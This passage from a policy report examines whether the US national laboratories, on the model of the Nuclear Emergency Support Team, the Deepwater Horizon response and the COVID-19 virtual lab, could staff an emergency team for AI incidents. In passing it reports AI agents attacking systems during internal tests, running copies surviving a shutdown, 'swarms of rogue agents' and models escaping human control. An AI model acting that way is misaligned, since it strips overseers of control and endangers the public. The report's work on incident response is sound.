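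Limited funding intensifies the competition. Laboratory researchers generally charge their hours to funded projects, so a manager who lends one to CAISI needs another budget to pay for the time. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that funding limits the programme. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a draft Senate bill would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Either way, a programme short of money is unlikely to lend its best people willingly.

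Genesis probably helps by providing computers and contacts but hurts by tying up staff, at least in the first few weeks of a crisis. The department could reduce this harm by adding a term to its awards that lets it pause projects and borrow their staff in an emergency. The memorandum that NIST and the department's Office of Science signed in August 2026 doesn't do this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the memorandum's purpose as advancing AI work under Genesis. The article also covers ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, which CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued without the Energy Department as a co-author.

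Genesis also makes it harder for the laboratories to claim independence. Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations records the department's memorandums with 24 organisations, some of which, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models. A laboratory that relies on a company's free models for its research has something to lose if it blames that company for a disaster. This conflict of interest is milder than that of an engineer who owns shares in the company, but Liu's four defence centres would not have it in the same form.

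### Bills that would give the department a standing role

Congress has considered several bills that would define the laboratories' role in AI testing. The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 would have required NIST and the Department of Energy to build shared testbeds. Senator Manchin's 2024 bill would have made the department responsible for evaluating AI risks, as part of a programme costing $2.4 billion a year for five years. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

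Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (U.S. Congress, 2025). Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's weights, code and training data. Those who refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would offer classified testing, draw up containment protocols and contingency plans, and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

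This would be a large change in a crisis, because the department that employs the scientists and owns the secure computers would also have the legal power to demand the model. The bill would apply once a company took steps to start training, so it would cover unreleased models. The July intrusion happened during internal tests, so a bill that covered only released models would have missed it. However, the bill does not list logs among the things a company must provide, although investigators could argue that a general phrase about necessary "materials and information" covers them. It also provides no funding.

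S. 2938 has not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to a copy of its record on Legisletter, a bill-tracking site. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing the swarms of rogue agents, but the House speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before its long election recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill lapses with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

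Competing proposals mostly favour the Commerce Department. The Frontier Act, a House bill, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing similar powers, including the right to send government auditors to test products, according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan ran as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and one of the Frontier Act's sponsors is rewriting it to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

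If Congress creates a federal AI evaluator, it will more likely build the evaluator around CAISI than around the laboratories. CAISI could then get legal powers but still have to ask another department for most of its scientists. A short clause entitling CAISI to call on the laboratories in an emergency might shorten mobilisation time more than the choice of department would.

### How much AI expertise the laboratories have

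The strongest claim for the laboratories came with the 2023 testbed bill, when Senator Luján's office (2023) wrote that the Department of Energy has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency, and that it alone has the computing and data to build and test advanced systems. This was plausible compared with other agencies. Secrecy also hides some of what the laboratories can do. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude, and the public knows only what Anthropic chose to describe. Similar work may exist for other companies' models.

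Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that neither the laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment has AI efforts large enough to avoid strategic surprise. They write that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mainly because it lacks computers and quick procurement and approval. They also say that structural and cultural barriers tie the laboratories to old ways of working, and they want a separate organisation inside the laboratories that is protected from those barriers.

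Both accounts come from people with something to gain. The senator's office wanted to give the department a mandate, and Generous and colleagues want national investment in places like the one where they work. Neither account includes a headcount. The Los Alamos paper deserves more weight on how ready the laboratories are, because its criticisms are specific and partly about Los Alamos itself. However, the paper is a year old, and Genesis has since given laboratory staff wider access to frontier models. This partly addresses the paper's complaint about tools, but not the shortage of people who study how models fail.

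There is less evidence on recruitment. The Federation of American Scientists warned in July 2026, in *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*, that the department risks falling short without more targeted hiring. The warning is about the department's own employees, while contractors hire the laboratory staff. But federal officials have to approve much of what the laboratories do, and a short-staffed office approves things slowly. The laboratories probably can't easily hire specialists in frontier models, because companies that are spending billions on single computing clusters want the same people. They probably compete better for nuclear physicists and weapons chemists, who have fewer other places to do that work.

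The laboratories therefore probably have deep expertise in weapons and computing but a much smaller group, perhaps dozens of people, who could help explain why an agent misbehaved. Generous and colleagues seem to share this worry. Their proposals for responding to an AI that escapes human control include an isolated computer for studying such systems, tighter secrecy about how to detect them, and dedicated teams with resources in place beforehand. They expect all of these to need legislation. The laboratories already staff dedicated teams of this kind for nuclear emergencies.

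## The US nuclear emergency teams staffed from the laboratories

The Department of Energy groups its standing teams for nuclear emergencies under the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). Its members search for hidden nuclear devices, help disarm them, map radioactive contamination and recover damaged American weapons. Most are laboratory scientists who volunteer to be on call alongside their ordinary jobs. NEST is probably the closest existing model for the standby arrangement that an AI institute would want with the laboratories.

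### From a hoax in Boston to a standing team

In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the government paid $200,000. Tilden and Boyd write in *Nerds, ninjas, and neutrons* (2023) that the scientists sent to search for the bomb landed at a different airport from their equipment, and that the team had no power drills to fit radiation detectors into its rented vans. The scientists never reached the city, according to the NPR story *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders*, published by Michigan Public. The threat was a hoax, but the response appalled President Ford. On 18 November 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, gave its Nevada office the job of finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and responding to bomb threats. Congress did not learn about the team for another three years.

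NEST later absorbed older units, some dating back to the Manhattan Project. In 2002 the "Search" in its name became "Support", which NNSA says was meant to emphasise its partnership with other departments. Tilden ran the NNSA office that oversees NEST and Boyd advised it, so their history is well informed but sympathetic to the team.

### Who answers a call, and who is in charge

A police chief or FBI agent who needs help calls the Energy Department's emergency operations centre, which is staffed day and night. For a small incident, NNSA sends the nearest Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) team. These teams work from 12 national laboratories, each covering the surrounding region, and are often the first NNSA responders to arrive.

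NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* describes the more specialised teams behind them. The National Search Team looks for hidden devices, and the Joint Technical Operations Team helps the FBI and the military disable them. Aircraft with radiation detectors map contamination. The National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC) at Lawrence Livermore predicts where the wind will carry a radioactive cloud, and another unit advises doctors on radiation injuries. Forensic teams analyse captured material or the debris of an explosion to work out where a device came from and who designed it. If a state or the lead federal agency needs more than a RAP team, NNSA can set up a monitoring centre that combines measurements from several agencies.

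NEST's role is only advisory. The FBI investigates nuclear threats inside the United States, and NEST is one of several agencies that would help it. A standard RAP team has eight members. A federal employee leads the team, a captain from the laboratory's contractor manages the work, a scientist interprets the data, and radiation-protection specialists take the measurements.

The people in the field are supported by a "home team" at the laboratories. When they find a device, they send images over a classified network to weapons experts there, who advise them on how to disable it. In the 1970s they sent the images by attaching slow fax machines to pay phones. When NASA launched its Perseverance rover in 2020 with almost 5 kilograms of plutonium on board, scientists at Livermore watched readings from air monitors around the launch site, ready to simulate the spread of a leak. NNSA bought a building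 in Albuquerque in fiscal 2026 to bring the home teams together.

NEST's scientists have also worked with university experts. In 1979 a thief stole uranium from a General Electric plant in North Carolina and sent a letter demanding $100,000. The FBI gave the letter to Murray Miron, a specialist in the psychology of language at Syracuse University, who worked in parallel with NEST's scientists. They correctly inferred that the writer probably worked at the plant and had no technical training. The evidence was a letter and a vial, which are much easier to share than the 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI's outside investigators had to search.

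### How quickly the teams can leave

NEST's managers set each team's readiness time. The times below come from NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024), Wisconsin Emergency Management's guide for state officials, *Federal Response Assets* (2017), and a Government Accountability Office audit, *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006).

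| Team | Stated time after the call | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First computer map of a radioactive cloud, at sites NARAC already supports | 5–10 minutes | Wisconsin Emergency Management, 2017 |
| The same map for any other site | 1–2 hours at most | Wisconsin Emergency Management, 2017 |
| RAP team ready to leave | 2 hours in working hours, 4 hours otherwise | NNSA, 2024 |
| RAP team at the scene | 4–6 hours | GAO, 2006 |
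| Search team ready to fly | 4 hours | GAO, 2006 |
| First, second and third monitoring teams on their way | 4, 12 and 24 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management, 2017 |
| Full monitoring centre working | 24–36 hours | Wisconsin Emergency Management, 2017 |

These are planning figures, and the older ones may have changed. The quickest product needs no travel and is available even sooner where NARAC already supports the site. Most NEST members are volunteers, but the organisation's speed has depended partly on permanent staff. The specialised search teams that could leave in four hours were full-time professionals when GAO audited them in 2006.

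### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania malfunctioned, and part of its core melted. By mid-afternoon a NEST helicopter was circling the plant, and its instruments hit their maximum reading when it found the radioactive plume. Teams from Brookhaven National Laboratory collected air, soil, plant and water samples. They had brought a new device, powered by a car battery, that could show within seconds whether the air contained dangerous amounts of radioactive iodine, and they found no significant amount.

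Late that evening the Energy Department's team briefed the governor, so decision-makers had a usable finding in less than a day. Tilden and Boyd write that the data helped persuade officials not to order a general evacuation, and that this saved lives because evacuations cause traffic deaths and displace the sick and elderly. That is plausible, although nobody can measure how many people an evacuation would have killed.

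A full response can take much longer. Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, crashed in northern Canada on 24 January 1978, and American and Canadian teams spent nine months searching 15,000 square miles for the debris.

### Cost, practice and criticism

Congress gave NEST about $268 million for fiscal 2026, down from $282 million the year before, according to the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget justification, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The 2026 figure is nearly 27 times CAISI's annual budget. The department has asked for $321 million for 2027 but may not get it, because a House committee's spending bill would give NNSA as a whole 17% less than it requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

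The last full headcount was in 2006, when GAO counted about 950 scientists, engineers and technicians and the whole emergency response programme cost about $90 million a year. In 2024, NNSA counted roughly 305 people in the RAP teams alone.

NEST's members practice often. They join an annual exercise on nuclear weapon accidents and regular "blind challenges" in which they have to disable a mock bomb full of booby traps. They also scan for radiation at a dozen or so large public events a year. In summer 2026 they covered World Cup events in 11 American host cities and several celebrations in Washington, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). Unplanned calls are also common. *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* (Hruby, 2024) describes nearly weekly deployments of the RAP teams. One call was about a radioactive puddle that a medical patient had left in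 a fast-food car park.

Training is also easy to cut, and the Energy Department deferred some NEST training in fiscal 2026. It plans to restore full readiness around spring 2027 if it gets the funding it has requested, so the readiness times above may currently be optimistic.

In 1994 more than 800 people from several agencies took part in Mirage Gold, a NEST exercise that simulated a terrorist threat in New Orleans, and disarmed two mock nuclear devices. Charles Beers, the Energy Department official in charge of the exercise, wrote afterwards that the organisers had given the teams an unfair advantage by moving NEST equipment into place beforehand and leaking the bomb's location and type. They had also left out state and local police. An AI exercise in which the company hands over complete logs on the first morning would give responders the same kind of unfair advantage.

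In 2006, GAO criticized the Energy Department for concentrating key emergency capabilities at two sites, on air force bases in Nevada and Maryland. The department gave these sites the lowest level of physical security its rules allowed because, it said, its emergency equipment was spread around the country. GAO found that the two sites held the only suitable aircraft and the best-trained teams for dealing with contamination, and that the department had no contingency plan for losing them. The department disputed the security finding, but GAO was still raising the issue in testimony in November 2007.

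### What an AI team could copy

NEST's most useful feature is that the Energy Department budgets money every year, laboratory by laboratory, for the office that runs it. In fiscal 2026 Brookhaven received about $2.9 million and Idaho about $6.9 million. Not all of this pays for emergency duty, since the office also funds forensics and threat research. But the money gives a laboratory a reason to keep people trained and to release them in an emergency. The public description of the TRAINS taskforce, which links CAISI to ten laboratories, mentions no similar payment.

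Volunteers with day jobs would suit an AI emergency team well, provided their jobs keep them close to current models. A radiation physicist stays competent on radiation through ordinary work, but a fusion scientist who uses a chatbot to write code would not learn how AI agents go wrong. An AI team would therefore have to recruit more narrowly than NEST does, which is a serious restriction if the laboratories have only dozens of suitable people.

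NEST's volunteers also hold high-level security clearances before an emergency begins. An AI team drawn from the weapons laboratories could do the same at little extra cost, because many laboratory staff already need clearances for their usual work.

Public events let NEST's staff practise without inventing emergencies. At every Super Bowl they run through much of the routine of a real search, and usually find nothing. CAISI and its partners could use some tests of unreleased models in the same way, by calling in the reserve with little notice and asking it for a written finding within two days. These tests also produce a record of how a model normally behaves. GAO praised a similar record in the nuclear case, a survey of New York's ordinary background radiation that helps searchers spot anything new. The city's police paid about $800,000 for it in 2005, from federal grants. But the Energy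 Department and the Department of Homeland Security each thought such surveys were the other's job, and no other major city had one. CAISI, the NSA and the laboratories could easily make the same mistake with AI testing, each assuming that another was responsible.

A single chain of command would be harder to copy, because nobody has settled who would lead the response to an AI emergency. NEST did not start with good coordination either. The agencies worked together better only after the recriminations that followed Mirage Gold, twenty years after Boston.

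### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear physics changes slowly. The detectors that NEST's vans carried around New York after September 2001 would still detect plutonium today, and its experts keep a database of weapon designs that remains useful for decades. An AI team's knowledge may be out of date within months, so two exercises a year would not be enough. Even when the science is stable, a response can fail. In 1980 an extortionist left a bomb containing nearly half a ton of dynamite in a Nevada casino. FBI, military and NEST specialists studied it for more than 30 hours, evacuated the area and tried to disable it with a small charge, but they set off a booby trap and the explosion destroyed much of the building. The specialists understood the physics but had not seen this device before, and an AI team will often be in the same position with a misbehaving model.

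The US government also owns most of the relevant nuclear knowledge because it designed the weapons, while private companies own the frontier AI models. Although a private company ran the reactor at Three Mile Island, the radiation left the site, and a helicopter could measure it without anyone's permission. By contrast, the evidence of what an AI agent did, and especially why, is on the AI company's computers.

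Relying on somebody else's inspection can send NEST to the wrong ships, as happened in late 2005. A radiation alarm went off at a port in Sri Lanka, and the suspect container left on one of up to six ships before anyone could check it. The most likely candidate was a load of scrap metal bound for Mumbai, but the Indian authorities said they had inspected it and found nothing. NEST teams then boarded three other ships, one near Europe and two off the American coast, and found nothing. The United States persuaded India to look again with better equipment, and inspectors found the source, a discarded industrial instrument, in the Mumbai container. OpenAI's outside investigators also had to ask again before they got nearly complete records.

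A failing model also has no single place for a team to go, which is partly an advantage. NEST's leaders have worried for decades about how long it takes to reach a bomb, and they now train and equip FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to start work before the specialists arrive. An AI team could be almost entirely a home team, with no aircraft or regional bases. OpenAI's outside investigators did work on its premises, but their delays did not come from travel.

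The disadvantage is that models can be copied in a way that bombs can't. Even OpenAI overlooked a running copy when it shut down the models behind the July attack. No search team could recover every copy of an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

It is also harder to know when to call an AI team. In NEST's New York search, if a van's detectors passed a set threshold, a second van with a more precise instrument came to check, and the laboratories judged the result. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold at which an AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. RAND adds that detection depends mainly on the developers, with little independent checking, and that better containment will require advances in technical AI safety. RAND was not writing about NEST, but all three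 gaps would be problems for an AI team modeled on NEST. A team on two hours' notice would not have helped OpenAI in June, when its staff had early warnings but did not treat them as an emergency.

### Proposals for an AI version

The proposals for AI emergency teams borrow mostly from fields other than nuclear bomb response. In October 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, recommended a rapid response team sponsored by several agencies. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) took cybersecurity as the model and warned against duplicating existing cybersecurity efforts. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on civil aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Under this regime, companies would define in advance what counts as an incident and promptly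 notify a government agency when one occurred.

Cybersecurity is the better model for fast-changing technology in private hands. But its responders usually work for a victim who wants them there, whereas an AI company may be both the attacker and the only holder of the evidence. Placing government auditors inside AI companies, as resident inspectors are placed inside nuclear power plants, would address that problem more directly than any reserve could. On-site auditors would know where the logs are and which engineer to ask before a crisis began. Volunteers from the laboratories, or from the national reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI has proposed, would then provide extra staff.

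The cost would be modest. NEST's 2005 budget was about $95,000 for each of the 950 members GAO reported. At that rate, an AI team of 200 would have cost $19 million a year, or a little over $30 million at today's prices. This estimate is rough because an AI team would spend money on computing where NEST spends it on aircraft, and people who understand frontier models may cost more than radiation specialists. Even at double the estimate, the team would cost about a quarter of what the government now spends on NEST, though six times CAISI's whole budget.

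NNSA has already begun to build part of this capacity. The office that runs NEST also runs the Nuclear Threat Science programme, which leads the agency's work on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The department wants to raise the programme's budget from $148 million to $200 million in fiscal 2027, partly to keep experts who can quickly judge what a frontier model can reveal about nuclear weapons. Those experts could help within days if somebody used a model to design a bomb, because they would already have clearances, classified computers and colleagues on call. NNSA would need to recruit different people to respond to an agent that had broken out of a test.

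## Laboratories mobilised without a standing team: the 2010 oil spill and COVID-19

NEST's scientists train for the emergencies they respond to, but in 2010 and 2020 the government asked the laboratories for help with emergencies they had no standing team for. The first, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is the closest precedent for government scientists investigating a failing technology that a private company owns and understands better than they do.

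On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, under about a mile of water. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil poured into the sea until 15 July. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft written that November by staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, is the fullest account of the effort to stop it. It is based largely on interviews with people from BP, the government and the industry.

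### Who came, and when

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had at most five people overseeing BP's work in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Another thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. CAISI would be at much the same disadvantage in staff and expertise when dealing with a frontier developer.

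Staff from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories came to BP's headquarters in early May. Sandia's history dates their arrival to 1 May, although that date may just stand for the month. On 10 May, after BP had failed to capture the oil with a large steel dome, President Obama told the energy secretary, Steven Chu, to form a scientific team. Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, telephoned several prominent scientists the next day, and they met BP in Houston on the morning of 12 May. One was Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. Chu's deputy for the effort, Tom Hunter, was about to retire as director of Sandia, where he had worked mainly on nuclear weapons.

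The Department of Energy reported that the laboratories kept at least six to eight experts on site and that more than 150 of their staff had worked directly on the response. Most must therefore have worked off site, as NEST's home team does. Neither the department's summary nor the National Commission's staff paper records who paid for their time. The laboratories did at least some of the work at the department's request, which suggests, but does not prove, that the department paid.

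According to Sandia Lab News' *Behind the scenes of Deepwater Horizon*, one of Sandia's first jobs was to use the outer shape of a kinked section of the broken riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig, to work out how many pipes were inside. In mid-May, at Chu's suggestion, the laboratories helped BP take gamma-ray images of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should have sealed the well. The images suggested that its most important valve had at least partly closed. The laboratories had helped produce this useful finding within about two weeks of arriving, but advising on strategy took longer because the scientists first had to learn deepwater petroleum engineering. The commission's staff judged that the government had no effective oversight until late May.

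### Getting data from BP

BP gave the government information only when officials asked for it. Officials therefore had to know what to ask for, which was hard while they were still learning the subject. Chu's team also had no formal place in the chain of command. MMS and the Coast Guard, which had to approve BP's procedures, worked on the third floor of BP's building, and the laboratory staff sat on the eighteenth. One MMS employee who was there for more than two months never dealt with the laboratory team and did not know what it was working on.

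Relations changed after 28 May, when BP gave up on a "top kill", a three-day attempt to force the oil back down by pumping heavy drilling mud into the top of the well. BP's teams met through the night to discuss the failure, partly behind closed doors. The regional director of MMS and a Coast Guard admiral walked into one meeting and said they had a right to be there, which surprised BP's staff because officials had apparently never insisted before. By mid-June the laboratory engineers and Chu's advisers had a formal process for sending requests to BP. On 19 June the Coast Guard told BP to submit every containment decision for review before acting on it, and to include the limitations of its equipment.

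The laboratories took about six weeks to get a formal way of requesting data, although BP was not hostile and had openly asked its competitors for help. The government also had more power over BP than CAISI or AISI has over an AI company, because a Coast Guard admiral had to give final approval for every operation around the well.

BP's worries about confidentiality continued during and after the response. Before the final test of the well, BP warned government staff that the results were market-sensitive and that sharing them risked insider trading. *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) left out BP's reservoir figures because they were proprietary. Engineers from rival oil companies had even less access. The government consulted them on disorganised conference calls of thirty or more people, where they rarely had non-public data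 and worried about being sued for their advice. A university professor who joined an AI response only by telephone would probably be just as limited.

Garwin (2010) wrote in *Science (and Technology) to Tame a Wild Deep-sea Oil Well* that Chu's advisers had no mandate to investigate the accident itself, even though its causes affected how to stop the flow. OpenAI's outside investigators worked under a similar restriction.

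### Measuring the flow

For the first month the government officially estimated that 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping. The true figure was about 60,000. Laboratory engineers used the official estimate to model the top kill and concluded that BP would have to pump more than 20 barrels of mud a minute. Their calculations may have been sound, but the estimate was too low by a factor of 12. BP reached 80 barrels a minute and still failed. In January 2011 *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts*, a Louisiana State University review for the commission's staff, found that BP would have needed more than 109 barrels a minute for a reasonable chance of success, and that pumping so fast could have damaged the blowout preventer.

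The government announced a higher estimate of the flow on 27 May, the day after the top kill began, and the laboratories then worked to improve it. Six scientists at Berkeley Lab set aside their other work for the first two weeks of June to make their own estimate. *Nodal Analysis Estimates of Fluid Flow from the BP Macondo MC252 Well* (Guthrie, Pawar and colleagues, 2010) combined estimates from teams at several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest. These calculations depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the damaged equipment. Berkeley's estimate varied greatly depending on how easily oil was assumed to move through the reservoir.

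Measuring the flow precisely required better instruments. The blowout preventer had only one working pressure sensor, which could be wrong by 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The government pushed BP to put two sensors accurate to 2 psi in the capping stack, a smaller set of valves that BP was about to bolt on top. The laboratories then knew the exact shape of the channel the oil was flowing through and the pressure inside it, so they could calculate the flow as BP closed the valves (Ratzel, 2011, *Experiences in Supporting Deepwater Horizon Accident Recovery Efforts*). They concluded that the flow had fallen from 62,000 barrels a day to 53,000. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* put the total at 4.9 million barrels, plus or minus 10%.

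The government published these figures on 2 August, more than two weeks after the oil had stopped. Accurate measurement came far too late to help plan the top kill. The sensors are the useful precedent for an AI investigation. An institute could ask a company to add logging and rerun the model under known conditions, instead of reconstructing everything from records the company kept for other reasons.

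### Deciding whether the well could stay shut

Within a week of the blowout, BP had discussed capping the well, but it dropped the idea after the top kill failed. Its engineers suspected the mud had escaped through rupture disks, weak points built into one of the well's outer pipes to relieve pressure. If those disks had burst, closing the top of the well could force oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where it would be almost impossible to contain. The laboratories calculated that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped that way, but they could not rule out burst disks. The government and BP therefore concentrated on collecting the oil.

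In mid-June the government set up a Well Integrity Team of scientists from the US Geological Survey, universities and other agencies, and engineers from the three weapons laboratories. The team estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before any reached the seabed. The government decided to allow a leak of no more than 20,000.

BP and the government then agreed what to do for each possible result before closing the valves. If the pressure settled below 6,000 psi, the well was probably leaking badly and BP would reopen it within six hours. If the pressure rose above 7,500 psi, the test could run for 48 hours. A pressure in between could mean a slow leak or a reservoir that had lost more oil than expected, and the well could stay shut for 24 hours while they worked out which.

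Two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. The government postponed the test for a day and consulted more experts overnight. By ten the next morning, those experts had decided the risks were manageable. Universities could supply people quickly at this stage. Peter Flemings, a University of Texas geoscientist, was in BP's crisis centre within a couple of days, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013).

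BP closed the well on 15 July, and the pressure reached about 6,600 psi, which was in the uncertain range. One member of the Well Integrity Team estimated a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Within an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well, with Garwin arguing for this most strongly. Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook reminded officials that both sides had agreed to allow 24 hours for a reading like this one. At the estimated rate, the leak would also have taken nearly six days to reach the agreed limit of 20,000 barrels.

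Working overnight in California, Paul Hsieh of the Geological Survey built a computer model of the reservoir. He used data BP had supplied at earlier meetings and a colleague's phone photograph of the new pressure readings. His model showed that a well with no leak would produce the same pressure if the blowout had drained more of the reservoir than expected. BP made a similar case the next morning, and the government kept the well shut, reviewing the decision every six hours at first. Weeks of monitoring found no leak.

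Hsieh, who did not work for a national laboratory, could answer in one night because he already knew the problem and had most of the data. His case supports preparing a small team more than calling in a large one.

### Whether the laboratories helped

Ratzel, who co-led the laboratories' team, was convinced it had added value. In *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon*, McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012) wrote that the scientists' work gave the government confidence in each step BP took. All of them had led the response, so they were judging their own work.

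Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, thought the scientists had slowed the company down. Some of the laboratory staff in Houston complained about Chu's advisers, whose ideas could take a lot of work to disprove. At the advisers' request, BP fitted a pressure gauge to a loose cap over the well, and scientists from three laboratories tried to interpret its readings, though the gauge was probably frozen. But Garwin made a much better suggestion at the first meeting, which was to collect oil through the blowout preventer's side pipes. From mid-June, BP used this method to draw off and burn up to 10,000 barrels a day.

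The blog Bud's Offshore Energy makes a more serious but probably unfair charge, that Chu stopped the top kill over the objections of BP's engineers and so let the well flow for another 48 days. BP executives and government advisers both told the National Commission's staff that they had agreed to stop. To succeed, BP would also have had to pump mud much faster than it had. An AI institute that overruled a company could expect similar charges.

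The scientists seem to have helped most by making BP plan for the worst. To do this, they needed technical confidence, which they had built up by June, and access to BP's plans, which they got only after officials insisted.

### The National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory

In March 2020 the Department of Energy joined all 17 of its national laboratories in a National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory (NVBL) to work on COVID-19. China had reported the first cluster of cases two to three months earlier, at the end of December. NVBL had no building of its own. Senior officials from the department and the laboratories ran it together, and outsiders could reach all the laboratories' facilities through a single "front door".

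Unlike the oil spill work, NVBL had a clear budget. The department's Office of Science received $99.5 million from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law passed that month, according to Berkeley Lab's *SARS-CoV-2 COVID-19 Strategic Plan* (2020). Accounts differ on whether NVBL or the money came first. The Department of Energy (2022) wrote that it set up NVBL with the CARES Act money, but the energy secretary wrote in an award letter that NVBL's creation had persuaded Congress to provide it. If the secretary is right, the laboratories organised themselves before they had the funds, though by no more than a few weeks.

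The projects covered testing, possible drugs, shortages of medical supplies, the spread of the disease and the movement of the virus through buildings (Department of Energy, *R&D for Rapid Response to the COVID-19 Crisis*, 2021). Ten laboratories worked on testing. The CARES Act money also paid for outside scientists to use the department's supercomputers (Department of Energy, *NVBL Projects*).

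According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories also offered secure computers for protected health data, which the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies were already using. In an AI crisis, similar computers could hold a chatbot's conversation logs.

It is harder to say how quickly NVBL produced anything useful. In July 2020, four months after NVBL began, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory unites DOE labs against COVID-19* (2020) still described the laboratories as mobilising, although some projects may have delivered results by then. Buchanan (2021), in slides for one of the department's advisory committees, reported that NVBL had supported national, state and local decision-makers. The published assessments come mainly from the department, and praise in an award letter for an "unprecedented level of coordination" is weak evidence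 that the work changed anyone's decisions.

### How the two mobilisations compare

| | Oil spill, 2010 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the call | About 11 days for the first laboratory staff, 21 for Chu's advisers | Two to three months |
| From the call to the first output | About two weeks, for the images of the blowout preventer | Unclear |
| Money | No public record of who paid | $99.5 million from Congress |
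| Longest known delay | About six weeks to get a formal route to BP's data | The two to three months before NVBL existed |

NVBL's scientists could study the virus without a company's permission, and many already worked on biology or had suitable equipment. A crisis over an open-weight model would be closer to this case. A failure inside a company's own systems would be more like the oil spill, where the laboratories arrived much sooner but then had to wait for access.

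A standby arrangement could have removed most of the delay in calling people in 2010, and an agreement on data could have removed much of the six weeks. Even with both, the weapons scientists would still have needed several weeks to learn deepwater drilling.

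## Safety institute consortia and research grants as a pool of experts

Researchers who already study how AI models fail would have less to learn in an AI crisis than the weapons scientists did in Houston. Both institutes have formal links with many of these researchers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations, and AISI gives grants to academics and nonprofits. The institutes know who the researchers are and have agreements with their employers, but none of them is on call.

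### The NIST consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the consortium began work the following January. Its members include state and local governments, nonprofits, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Each member signs a CRADA, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. In its original call for members, NIST asked them to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for workshops and visiting researchers.

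It is hard to identify much that the consortium finished. In May 2026 NIST said it had brought members together to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, but did not name any. NIST also announced that it was dropping "safety" from the name, making it the NIST AI Consortium, and shifting its focus to measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Members could stay without reapplying but had to sign an amendment to their agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July, give August 2026 as the expected date for work to "resume in earnest", which suggests that work had slowed or paused before then.

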